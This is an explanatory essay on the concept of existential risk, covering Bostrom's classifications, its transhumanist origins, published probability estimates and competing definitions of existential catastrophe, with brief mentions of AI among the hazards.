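# Classifications of existential risk and the transhumanist case for managing hazards

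## Existential risk and transhumanism: the background

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. All-out nuclear war, an engineered virus, or a world government that permanently stopped civilisation from developing may each pose such a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), which also sorted the possible disasters into classes and proposed policies for avoiding them. Bostrom was then a leading figure in transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. His classes are hard to understand without knowing something of what transhumanists hoped for.

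### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a pathogen, a weapon or an asteroid. A risk is the prospect that the harm will occur, and it grows with the probability and severity of the harm. A catastrophe is the harmful event itself. The distinction helps explain how a telescope survey can lower the risk from asteroids without changing the asteroids themselves. If astronomers see one coming, they have time to arrange for its deflection.

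People often compare risks by expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bostrom cites an estimate that an asteroid at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance of a hit in any one century is about 1 in 5,000. If such a hit would kill one billion people, a figure used here only for illustration, the expected number of deaths per century is one billion divided by 5,000, or 200,000. A deflection programme that halved the probability would save an expected 100,000 lives per century, although in almost every century it would save nobody.

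Some people strongly object to weighing risks by expected value, and their objection applies most strongly to existential risk, where the probabilities may be small and the losses are as large as possible. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), writing that many theories of value imply that even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

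Bostrom treats the probabilities in such sums as estimates. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, and the first that humans created, because people have to act on their best estimate and nobody could then rule the disaster out. A risk in this sense can therefore disappear when someone finishes a calculation, even if nothing has changed except what people know.

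The related term "global catastrophic risk" covers any risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe, but Bostrom does not class it as an existential one because humanity could eventually rebuild.

### Transhumanism and the posthuman

In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom wrote that transhumanists reject the assumption that the human condition stays fundamentally the same even as wealth, tools and culture change. His fuller definition, in the *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), describes transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. The movement holds that fundamentally improving the human condition is possible and desirable, especially through technologies that eliminate ageing and enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The field studies what such technologies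 would bring, including their "potential dangers".

Some transhumanists hope to become posthuman, which means having basic capacities that exceed those of present humans so far that the word "human" no longer clearly applies. Bostrom writes that a posthuman could be an artificial intelligence built from scratch, an "upload" (a human mind transferred to a computer), or a biological person after many small enhancements that add up to a profound change. He warns that "posthuman" does not mean whatever comes after humanity, since a world with posthumans may still have humans in it.

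*The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), is the movement's shortest statement of its principles. Bostrom was one of its 22 authors. Various people revised the text over the following decade, and in March 2009 the board of Humanity+, the main transhumanist organisation, adopted the current version. Most of its eight clauses set out familiar transhumanist aims, such as overcoming ageing, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth", and allowing people wide personal choice over enhancement. But clause 3 recognises "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies", and describes realistic scenarios, some drastic and some subtle, in which humanity loses most or all of what it values. Clause 5 lists aims that should be "urgent priorities, and heavily funded", starting with the reduction of existential risks, followed by preserving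 life and health, relieving grave suffering and improving human foresight.

That clause was added later. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) reprints an earlier, seven-clause version of the Declaration that does not contain the phrase "existential risk". The earlier version describes two possible tragedies: the benefits of technology failing to arrive because of "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", and intelligent life going extinct in some disaster or war involving advanced technology. By 2009, the complaint about technophobia was gone and the Declaration called for funding the reduction of existential risk. The 2002 paper and the discussion it started came between the two versions.

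### How the concept arose

People worried about human extinction long before there were transhumanists. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the idea from Romantic fiction, such as Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945 and the 1980s studies of "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks out the sun. Most of these writers considered one danger at a time, but in 1979 the novelist and biochemist Isaac Asimov published a book of possible catastrophes.

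In *The End of the World*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) surveyed threats ranging from deadly diseases to high-energy physics experiments. He also presented the Doomsday argument, which starts from the premise that you are a random draw from all the people who will ever live. Your position among them would be surprisingly early if far more people were still to come than have lived so far, but unremarkable if humanity ended soon. According to the argument, your position is therefore evidence that the end is nearer than you would otherwise have thought. Bostrom thinks the argument may be sound in theory but that some of the conditions for applying it fail in the actual case. He still draws on Leslie's book, which he calls excellent and cites repeatedly, and he thanks Leslie for comments on the paper.

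The other source was nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, whose central idea was the assembler, a microscopic device with computer-controlled arms that would build objects molecule by molecule. It could make almost any chemically stable structure, including a copy of itself. Assemblers could in principle produce nearly anything cheaply and repair the body from within. They could also consume the biosphere if someone designed them to feed on organic matter. Bostrom writes that Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare the world for the technology and work towards its safe use.

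By 2001 the people around the institute had argued over these dangers for fifteen years. The popular fear was "grey goo", an accident in which replicating machines escape and multiply. Engineers had fairly good answers to that. They could avoid self-replication, make the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Deliberate misuse was harder to prevent. A destructive replicator looked easier to build than a worldwide defence against replicators, so there would probably be a dangerous period when the weapon existed but the defence did not. Mark Gubrud had argued in a conference paper that nanotechnology would also set off arms races less stable than the nuclear one, with each side under pressure to strike first. Outside this circle, many scientists doubted that such machines were possible.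 The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, maintained that non-biological assemblers of the kind Drexler proposed were impossible.

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the dispute to a general audience with an article in *Wired*. He called for relinquishment, meaning that researchers should give up work on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetics where the possible uses were too dangerous. His critics replied that a ban was unrealistic, that it would deprive people of great benefits, and that it might push the research underground or to less careful researchers.

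A year later Bostrom, then teaching philosophy at Yale, spoke at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto. The Future of Humanity Institute's entry for *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) gives the dates as 20–22 April 2001 and the talk's subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". Afterwards he offered Foresight's readers an expanded written version in a note, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper and pointed out his attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. On 12 May 2001 he announced the draft, already titled *Existential Risks*, on the mailing list of the Extropians, an optimistic and largely libertarian group that had been the centre of transhumanist discussion in the 1990s. The final version came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the movement's own scholarly journal, which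 had until shortly before been called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

Almost everyone who first heard or read Bostrom's argument already took radical technology seriously, and his choice of risks reflects that. He ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion more than a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) came fourth and asteroids tenth. In 2005 he conceded that little of what governments and companies by then called nanotechnology involved Drexler's assemblers. The top of the ranking is therefore dated, but the definition of existential risk doesn't depend on the ranking.

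Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Earth-originating intelligent life is a wider category than the human species and can include posthuman descendants. A loss of potential that leaves people alive also counts, provided it is both permanent and drastic. Beard and Torres date the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's paper. They see its novelty in the inclusion of such losses and in Bostrom's decision to treat the threats as a single category.

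### Why transhumanists drew up the list

Transhumanists looked forward to assemblers, uploads and superintelligent machines, and they were also among the first to list systematically how these technologies could cause an existential catastrophe. This was partly because they had thought about the technologies in more detail than almost anyone else, and anyone working out what a self-copying machine could build was likely to notice what it could destroy. Advances in gene editing that might slow ageing might also help someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Beard and Torres describe the harms coming gradually into view in the late 1990s, as transhumanists concentrated on the benefits.

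Transhumanists' concern with existential risk also came from how much they thought there was to lose. Someone who expects the future to resemble the present will measure the loss from extinction mainly in the lives of people now and of similar generations to come. The Transhumanist Declaration, however, describes humanity's potential as "still mostly unrealized". For anyone who agrees, extinction destroys far more than what exists today, and a civilisation that survives for ever at its present level also loses nearly all of that potential. This is why three of Bostrom's four classes concern futures in which intelligent life continues, at least for a long time, but never becomes posthuman or does so badly. It is also why he lists both the misuse of technology and the failure to develop it as disasters. A reader who does not share the transhumanists' hope may agree that extinction is the worst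 outcome but not consider a long, comfortable plateau a catastrophe.

How much a lost future matters also depends on whose interests count. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well as those of people alive now, so extinction is terrible chiefly because those future people would never exist. On the person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only the interests of existing people count, so extinction is terrible because of what it would do to them. Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's perspective to an impersonal theory, the form of utilitarianism that seeks to maximise total well-being. They also quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's well-known reply that utilitarians favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". Bostrom was more guarded in the 2002 paper. He noted that some of his classifications would change if what matters is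 that people alive now reach the posthuman future. He called this a "profound axiological problem", or a problem about what is valuable, and left it unresolved.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, gives a less charitable account of the concern with risk, treating it as a tactic for bringing transhumanism into the mainstream. The Extropians' politics and unguarded optimism had become a liability by the late 1990s, and in 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists that they would win more support if they concentrated on safety and fairness. Gleiberman argues that by admitting the dangers first, transhumanists protected the project from its critics while continuing to promote the same technologies. Bostrom would grant some of this, since he says openly in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in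 1998 partly to make the movement academically respectable. But the dates fit poorly with the claim that the concern began as a tactic. Drexler was writing about the strategic dangers of nanotechnology in 1986, and Bostrom gave his talk the year before Hughes offered his advice, to an audience already largely sympathetic to transhumanism.

Only part of the transhumanist movement turned its attention to catastrophe. Bostrom's history says that reducing existential risks was a central concern for "some transhumanists", and names Drexler, Bostrom himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about designing safe artificial intelligence. The essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* also describes utopian visions and catastrophist warnings side by side in transhumanist writing.

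The definition covers a nuclear winter, a stagnant world state and a misguided superintelligence, which have almost nothing in common except that each might deprive humanity of its future. Such risks can be sorted by how much they would destroy, by what kind of world they would leave behind, or by what would cause them. Bostrom and other transhumanists concluded that humanity should go on developing powerful technologies, with care over their order and pace, but accepting all of the categories does not commit anyone to that conclusion.

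## Placing a risk by its scope, severity and probability

Bostrom's 2002 paper begins with risks of every size, including car theft. It classifies them by scope (how many people are at risk), intensity (how badly each person would suffer) and probability. Scope and intensity form a grid of six cells, and Bostrom fills five of them with everyday or historical examples.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
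|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Fatal car crash |

People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least cope with its aftermath. A terminal one either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living as they hoped to. Bostrom counts permanent severe brain damage or a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a whole people. An endurable disaster can still be horrible. His examples include worldwide recessions, moderate global warming and even a new dark age, provided that they eventually pass.

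### Adding later generations

Bostrom enlarged the grid in the 2013 journal version of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Scope now has five levels. A personal risk affects one person, a local risk affects a region or a distinct group, and a global risk affects all or much of the living population. Above these, a trans-generational risk affects many generations, and a pan-generational risk affects all or almost all future generations. "Severity" replaces "intensity" and has three levels. Imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin people's lives, and crushing harm means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

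Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. Bostrom also allows for a wider scope and a worse severity, though he explores neither. A "cosmic" catastrophe would also destroy the potential for intelligent life in every part of the universe that events on Earth could ever reach, and "hellish" severity describes conditions much worse than death.

A risk's place on this grid depends on which generations the bad outcome would reach if it happened, and what it would do to them. One of Bostrom's examples from 2002 is a Nazi-style Reich that rules the world for ten years. It reaches everyone alive, so its scope is global. Most people live through it and humanity eventually recovers, so its severity is endurable. The same event can also belong in a second cell, depending on whose prospects are being assessed. For the groups that the regime persecutes,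 it is a local and crushing risk.

Now suppose that the regime perfects its surveillance and no revolt can ever succeed, so its scope becomes pan-generational. If its subjects live in misery, its severity is clearly crushing. If they live about as well as people do now but can never do better, its severity depends on the baseline used to measure the "reduction" in quality of life. Bostrom's baseline is what humanity could have achieved, so he would count this regime as crushing too, though not every definition of existential catastrophe would include it.

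A nuclear war with survivors is harder to place, because its scope depends on whether humanity recovers as well as on how many people die. A war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but Bostrom does not consider it an existential risk, since it would not permanently thwart humanity. An all-out war might kill most people alive. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation after several centuries, the war would be trans-generational, and if they never did, it would be pan-generational. Bostrom counts all-out war as an existential risk because we can't be sure that humanity would recover, but most of its probability could still lie in the lower cells.

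Ageing is hard to place on the 2002 grid. It kills people everywhere, so it looks like a global and terminal risk, yet humanity survives because new people replace those who die. Adding later generations to the scope axis only partly solves this, because if nobody ever cures ageing, it will kill people in every generation and so count as an existential risk again. Bostrom comes close to accepting this in a footnote to the 2002 paper, where he writes that if a good posthuman future has to include many of the people alive today, then the 150,000 deaths a day are already part of a potentially existential disaster.

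The pan-generational level also relies on a moral assumption, because extinction affects future generations only by preventing them from existing. For the 2013 grid, Bostrom assumes the impersonal view, on which a life of a given quality and length has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. On the person-affecting view, extinction harms only the people alive when it happens, so it is a global and crushing risk but not a pan-generational one.

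### Is the definition circular?

Between the two versions, Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković published another grid in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Under the accompanying definition, an existential risk is both trans-generational, which in 2008 meant affecting all generations that could ever exist, and terminal, which meant causing death or "permanently and drastically" reducing quality of life. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, calls this definition "tautological". An event that affects all future generations is already permanent, so the definition requires permanence twice. Torres sets the 2013 grid aside, but the objection also applies to it, with "pan-generational" in place of "trans-generational".

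Asking for the same thing twice may be clumsy, but it doesn't make the definition circular, because you can judge an event's scope and severity without already knowing what an existential risk is.

The second "permanently" may even be needed. Suppose a disease gave every child in every future generation one dreadful year and then left them healthy. It would affect all generations without permanently reducing anyone's quality of life, but without the second "permanently" in the definition, it might count as terminal. The word is redundant only if "terminal" describes the effect on humanity as a whole rather than on each person. Bostrom's 2002 wording allows both readings because he defines intensity by the effect on each individual and then applies "terminal" to whole populations.

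Torres argues more convincingly that the scope axis combines two different measures. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people an event affects at one time, while "trans-generational" describes how long the effects last. A survivable mutation that one person passes on to all their descendants has no cell of its own, because it is both personal and trans-generational. Torres would use three axes instead: how widely the harm spreads, how long it lasts, and whether it is endurable or terminal, in the dictionary sense of bringing something to an end. Ageing is then global and terminal but confined to each generation, and the loss of the Maldives to the sea is local and permanent.

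This is tidier, but existential risks no longer have their own cell. Extinction does, but a permanent world tyranny shares a cell with every other lasting, worldwide harm that people survive, however mild. Someone still has to decide which of those harms are drastic enough to count as existential.

### Probability as a state of knowledge

Bostrom suggests adding probability to the grid as a third dimension. If two risks have equal scope and severity, the more probable one is more serious. In 2002 he adds that a risk also matters more if people can greatly change its probability.

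Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. Existential risks usually can't be estimated by counting past cases, as an insurer counts car crashes, because humanity has never gone extinct and most of the dangers that worry him have no precedent. Asteroids are an exception, since astronomers can use smaller impacts to help estimate how often large ones happen.

The fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere shows why Bostrom doesn't insist on objective probabilities. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the bomb, ordered a study of the question before the test. Bostrom thinks the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of the risk of human extinction. Oppenheimer was like someone outside a cave who can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. It may be sensible to stay out, even though the cave is in fact empty.

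In 2013 Bostrom described a subjective probability as roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence now available. In 2002 he had illustrated the idea with the odds in a betting market, but added that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", because nobody could collect the winnings. He grants that by this standard people in earlier centuries may have been reasonable, given what they knew, to fear that a plague or a comet would end the world, and perhaps even to think that persecuting witches would help to prevent it.

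A subjective probability can change because the world changes or because people learn something. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example of each in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. Countries have cut greenhouse gas emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowers the risk of extreme warming. The United Nations' climate panel has also narrowed its likely range for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that this also lowers the estimated existential risk, but only because scientists have learned that very high warming was less likely than they had feared.

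### When the analysis may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let C be the catastrophe, S the case in which the argument is sound, and F the case in which it is flawed. Then

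$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(F)\,P(C \mid F)$$

A safety analysis gives only P(C | S), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The decision-maker needs P(C), the overall probability, and so has to estimate separately how likely the argument is to be sound and how likely the catastrophe is if it isn't.

Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so you give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, you give the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance. The first term of the formula is then 0.999 billionths, almost exactly the reported figure. The second is one thousandth of one thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

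A one in a thousand chance that an analysis is flawed is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals, which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

The flaw may be in the theory, in the model built on it, or in the calculations. A flawed theory led Lord Kelvin to estimate in the 19th century, from the planet's heat, that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay was warming it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A mistake in calculation can be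 as simple as confusing imperial and metric units, which led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

Estimates of existential risk can also rest on flawed arguments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One team put the probability below about two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, over a million times the reported risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers would see a surviving planet however rare such planets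 were. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

A different team, under the physicist Wit Busza, had calculated that on one set of assumptions the probability of catastrophe was below one in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of lawsuits against colliders, the physicist Adrian Kent then pointed out problems with the analysis. The team revised the bound to one in 50,000 and stopped offering a view on how much risk was acceptable.

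One objection to the correction is that an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true of ordinary probabilities, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that the correction would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can prove that holding on to it won't either, and with no plausible mechanism on either side, the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own paper, concluding that someone who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

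The correction's main weakness is that it depends on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea how to estimate. Changing that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total in the worked example from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The correction is a good reason to distrust a very small risk estimate, but it does not provide a reliable replacement.

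It is more useful as a guide to building a safety case. Independent arguments help, because the case fails only if all of them do. Physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create dangerous black holes argued first that any such holes would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that the Earth would have stopped. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

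The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that it might change 10% to 10.001%. Estimates of total existential risk are mostly of that size, but their more basic problem is that they rest largely on judgement, with no detailed calculation to correct.

### Estimates of the total risk

The early figures were personal judgements. The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* records that in 1996 Leslie put the risk at 30% over the next five centuries, or about 7% per century if the risk were constant. In 2002 Bostrom wrote, without setting a time limit, that putting the probability below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. Around the same time the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity even odds of surviving the 21st century. His prediction still attracts attention, as in Yetman (2026), *A Scientist From The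 Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*.

People often quote the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, alongside these figures. Its economists assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year in order to decide how far to discount benefits to future people who might never exist. Over a century that compounds to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* describes the 0.1% as an upper bound for modelling, and it makes more sense as an assumption than as a forecast.

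The best-known poll was an informal survey that organisers handed out at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses of the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 19% for human extinction from all causes. The medians for particular hazards were as follows.

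| Hazard | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |

The participants thought superintelligent AI and a natural pandemic were equally likely to kill a billion people. They thought AI was just as likely to kill everyone as to kill a billion, but that a natural pandemic was a hundred times less likely to cause extinction than a billion deaths. Severity affects this ranking much more than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

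Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and the respondents, who were attending a conference on global catastrophe, probably worried about it more than most people. The poll still became influential. The compiler of the *Database of existential risk estimates* bets that most of the database's readers have seen a figure from the poll, and believes the poll contributed to their own change of career.

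Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He estimated one in ten for AI that does not share human values, one in 30 for pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. The total allows for humanity taking the risks more seriously in future, and he thought the danger would be greater if it did not. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he meant the figures to show only the right order of magnitude. In 2024 Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new total because none of the estimates had moved far enough to change such round numbers.

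The most careful estimates so far come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular hazards and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%.

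More recent figures mostly concern AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is true of these numbers and of almost every figure above, but a lack of data is not evidence that the risk is small. Bostrom makes the same point about risks that nobody can quantify. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named 17 threats to health. According to *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026), the commission concluded that two of them, nuclear war and malicious AI, could wipe out humanity before 2100.

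The estimates vary partly because people were answering different questions. Bostrom and Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe, which can leave survivors, while the 2008 poll and the tournament asked about extinction. Hubinger's figure covers one hazard and ten years, Ord's covers all hazards and a hundred years, and Bostrom's has no end date. Who answers also matters, since people who think the risk is high are more likely to make a career of studying it.

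None of this explains the tournament, where both groups answered the same question in the same months and their answers still differed by a factor of six. The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the participants closer to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it didn't.

In 2025 the institute checked the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The experts' smaller error on AI does not show that their higher estimates of extinction risk are more reliable. They had also overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters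 had, so they may expect faster progress in technology generally, and fast progress is not necessarily dangerous. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

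## What must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential

Existential risk has had three main definitions since 2002, and which one is used determines which catastrophes that people survive belong in an estimate of the risk.

In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition to cover the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth and any lasting, drastic loss of its potential for "desirable" development. The 2002 version did not include the words "premature" and "desirable". Only premature extinction counts because even the most successful civilisation will end when the universe can no longer support it. If humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by then, Bostrom calls the outcome an existential success.

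Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord returned to defining it in terms of potential, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes this definition, along with Ord's explanation that most of the potential must be gone, with very little remaining.

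Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a wider test than extinction alone, though extinction would be simpler. To explain why, they imagine a regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the damage. They still recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is all you mean. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scientific review, cites Bostrom's definition but then uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* argues that "existential" suits extinction but not lost potential, and that people with different moral views may not agree that lost potential is a priority.

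### A collapse that ends in recovery

The definitions agree about most disasters but disagree about some that people might recover from. Suppose a war destroys industrial civilisation and leaves the survivors farming at subsistence level. On the best evidence at the time, there is a 10% chance that their descendants will ever rebuild. Four centuries later they do, and humanity's prospects are as good as they were before the war.

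Let the value of humanity's future before the war be 100, and let the value of immediate, painless extinction be 0. For simplicity, let a future without recovery also be worth 0. Just after the collapse, humanity has a 10% chance of recovery, so the expected value of its future is 10, and the war has destroyed 90% of the original value. When humanity recovers, the expected value returns to 100.

Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss. Suppose a war leaves humanity with little chance of recovery, but humanity eventually recovers. Under this definition, the survivors would say that the war was probably an existential catastrophe, but their descendants would say that it wasn't. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this unsatisfactory in the similar case of a world dictatorship with a slight chance of escape. People have the same reasons to avoid the dictatorship as to avoid any existential catastrophe,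 so it seems wrong not to call it one, but the name would be odd if they escaped. If existential catastrophes are defined by lost expected value, the war is one when it happens and remains one whatever comes later, and the recovery is a separate, very good event.

In his 2020 definition, Ord allows for "some remote chance of recovery" but deliberately leaves the threshold vague, so it is unclear whether a one-in-ten chance counts as remote.

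The philosopher Hilary Greaves works through these choices. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, states the test by expected value as an inequality. If C is the event, X is immediate and painless extinction, and V is the value of the future, then C is an existential catastrophe when

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

The left side is the expected value that the event destroys. The bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy, and α is the fraction of it that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. In the example, the left side is 90 and the bracket is 100. The war easily passes the test if α is 50% but just fails if α is 90%, because the loss would have to be greater than 90.

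| Definition | Verdict just after the collapse | Verdict after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Probably yes | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | Yes | Yes, but a very good event followed |
| Ord, 2020 | Yes, if 10% is a "remote" chance | The same |
| Greaves, with α at 50% | Yes | Yes, but a very good event followed |

All of these definitions except the first give people a strong reason to prevent the war. The choice of definition has some effect on estimates of the total risk. Out of a hundred such collapses, about 90 would be existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition and all 100 on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

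Greaves also considers defining existential catastrophe by the value that an event actually turns out to destroy, which gives the same results here as Bostrom's definition. The difficulty is that a trivial act can then count as an existential catastrophe. For example, helping someone across the road would count if the delay changed which people were later born and one of them founded a permanent world dictatorship. Greaves finds this only a little strange, since nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and not helping was just as likely to end badly.

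Counting only the harm within the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami, would avoid the result, but human extinction would no longer count as existential, because most of the loss comes in the ages afterwards. You could instead count only foreseeable consequences, but then you might as well use expected value.

### Potential and expected value

"Potential" might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves argues that on this reading almost nothing could reduce potential. The best future would still be possible under a dictatorship that had a 1% chance of being overthrown. Strictly speaking, it would still be possible even after extinction, since a freak quantum fluctuation could reassemble everyone.

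A permanent dictatorship would also leave humanity's potential intact if "potential" meant how well things would be expected to go with humanity doing the best it could. The dictators are part of humanity, and the best they could do is resign. Greaves concludes that the only useful meaning of "potential" is expected value, and that saying "expected value" would be less confusing.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition works well for someone who is optimistic about the future, but less well for a pessimist. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and will otherwise end up with nothing, so the expected value is 10. A world government then fixes civilisation for ever at a level worth 10. No expected value has been lost, so the definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe. Yet humanity can now never have more than a tenth of what was possible. Ord writes in *The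 Precipice* that merely locking in the current state of civilisation would count as an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. The idea of potential captures this loss, which expected value leaves out, even if nobody has defined potential precisely.

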